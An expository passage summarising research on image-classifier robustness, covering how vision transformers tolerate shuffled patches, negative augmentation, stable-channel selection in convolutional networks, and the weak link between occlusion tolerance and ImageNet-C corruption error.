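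### Features that survive shuffling

Tolerating shuffled patches may not be desirable, because a person often can't recognise the object in such an image. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, argue that a network that still recognises it must be relying on something other than the object's overall structure. Their ViT-B/16 correctly classified 84.1% of intact images and 57.8% of images shuffled in 32-pixel pieces. With 24-pixel pieces, which did not line up with its patches, its accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar convolutional network. The smaller pieces probably account for part of the drop from 57.8%.

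To test whether these surviving features are reliable, they trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images and tested it on unshuffled ones. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points on clean ImageNet images but by 17 on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, and it also fell clearly on ImageNet-C. The features that survive shuffling are therefore good enough for ordinary photographs but unreliable when images are corrupted or in a different style.

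Qin and colleagues then trained transformers not to use these features. They call the method negative augmentation, because it uses altered images as examples that the network should not recognise. One version adds a penalty for confident answers on an altered image $\tilde x$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}(x)-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to category $k$, and $K$ is the number of categories. The penalty is smallest when all categories are equally likely. Another version pushes apart the network's answers for the normal and altered images. The altered images have their patches shuffled or individually rotated, or their centre replaced with patches from the edges.

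The table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy in percent before and after adding the most effective of these combinations.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 and 78.2 | 50.8 and 52.4 |
| RandAugment | 79.1 and 79.1 | 55.2 and 56.7 |
| AugMix | 78.8 and 79.0 | 57.8 and 58.8 |
| RandAugment, ImageNet-21K first | 84.4 and 84.5 | 67.2 and 68.0 |

The gains are small, but clean accuracy barely changed in the last three rows, so the networks became more resistant to corruption, not just better at classification. With RandAugment, the gain grew from 0.7 points at the mildest severity to 1.9 at the fourth. The method processes twice as many images per training step, but doubling the batch size without it made the standard network worse. As the transformers became more robust to corruption, they lost their tolerance of shuffling, and their accuracy on the altered images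 fell almost to chance.

### Robust and non-robust features in convolutional networks

Recent work finds fragile features in convolutional networks too. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, studied individual channels instead of image patches. For a feature $z$ that changes to $\hat z$ when corruption $h$ changes image $x$, they measured

$$D=\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}$$

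and called the feature robust if $D$ was below a chosen threshold. In ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell with depth under both Gaussian noise and fog.

They then kept only half of the channels in the first stage and retrained a final classification layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy to corruption when they kept the most stable half than the least stable. Stability alone doesn't make a feature useful, since a channel with the same output for every image would be perfectly stable.

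Their training method selects the more stable channels and adds copies of their filters with the weights flipped or rearranged. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 and ConvNeXt-B's from 53.6 to 50.7, although each network lost about one point of clean accuracy. Neither network contains attention, so reducing reliance on fragile features can improve robustness whichever token mixer a network uses.

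### Occlusion tolerance and ImageNet-C error

Bai and colleagues' results for ResNet-50s trained with different augmentations suggest that robustness to missing patches and robustness to ImageNet-C are unrelated, even though DeiT-S beats a conventionally trained ResNet-50 on both.

| Network and augmentation | Accuracy with textured patches (%) | Average corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 19.7 | 57.9 |
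| ResNet-50, RandAug and MixUp | 31.7 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50, all three | 48.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| DeiT-S, all three | 47.7 | 48.0 |

Among the four augmented ResNets, the one most robust to textured patches has the highest corruption error, and the least robust has the lowest. DeiT-S and the ResNet trained with all three augmentations are about equally robust to textured patches, but their corruption errors differ by 6 points.

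Comparing ConvNeXt with Swin without adversarial patches gives a similar result. Swin handles missing and foreign patches better, but ConvNeXt does better on ImageNet-C. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports an mCE of 46.8 for ConvNeXt-B, compared with the 54.4 that Yu and colleagues list for Swin-B. Swin may do better on covered images because it can give bad patches little weight, but this evidently doesn't give it an advantage when corruption affects the whole image.

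When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S still tolerated missing patches better, but its mCE was worse, at 84.0 against 77.3. This DeiT-S classified only 52.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so its generally low accuracy may explain much of its high corruption error.
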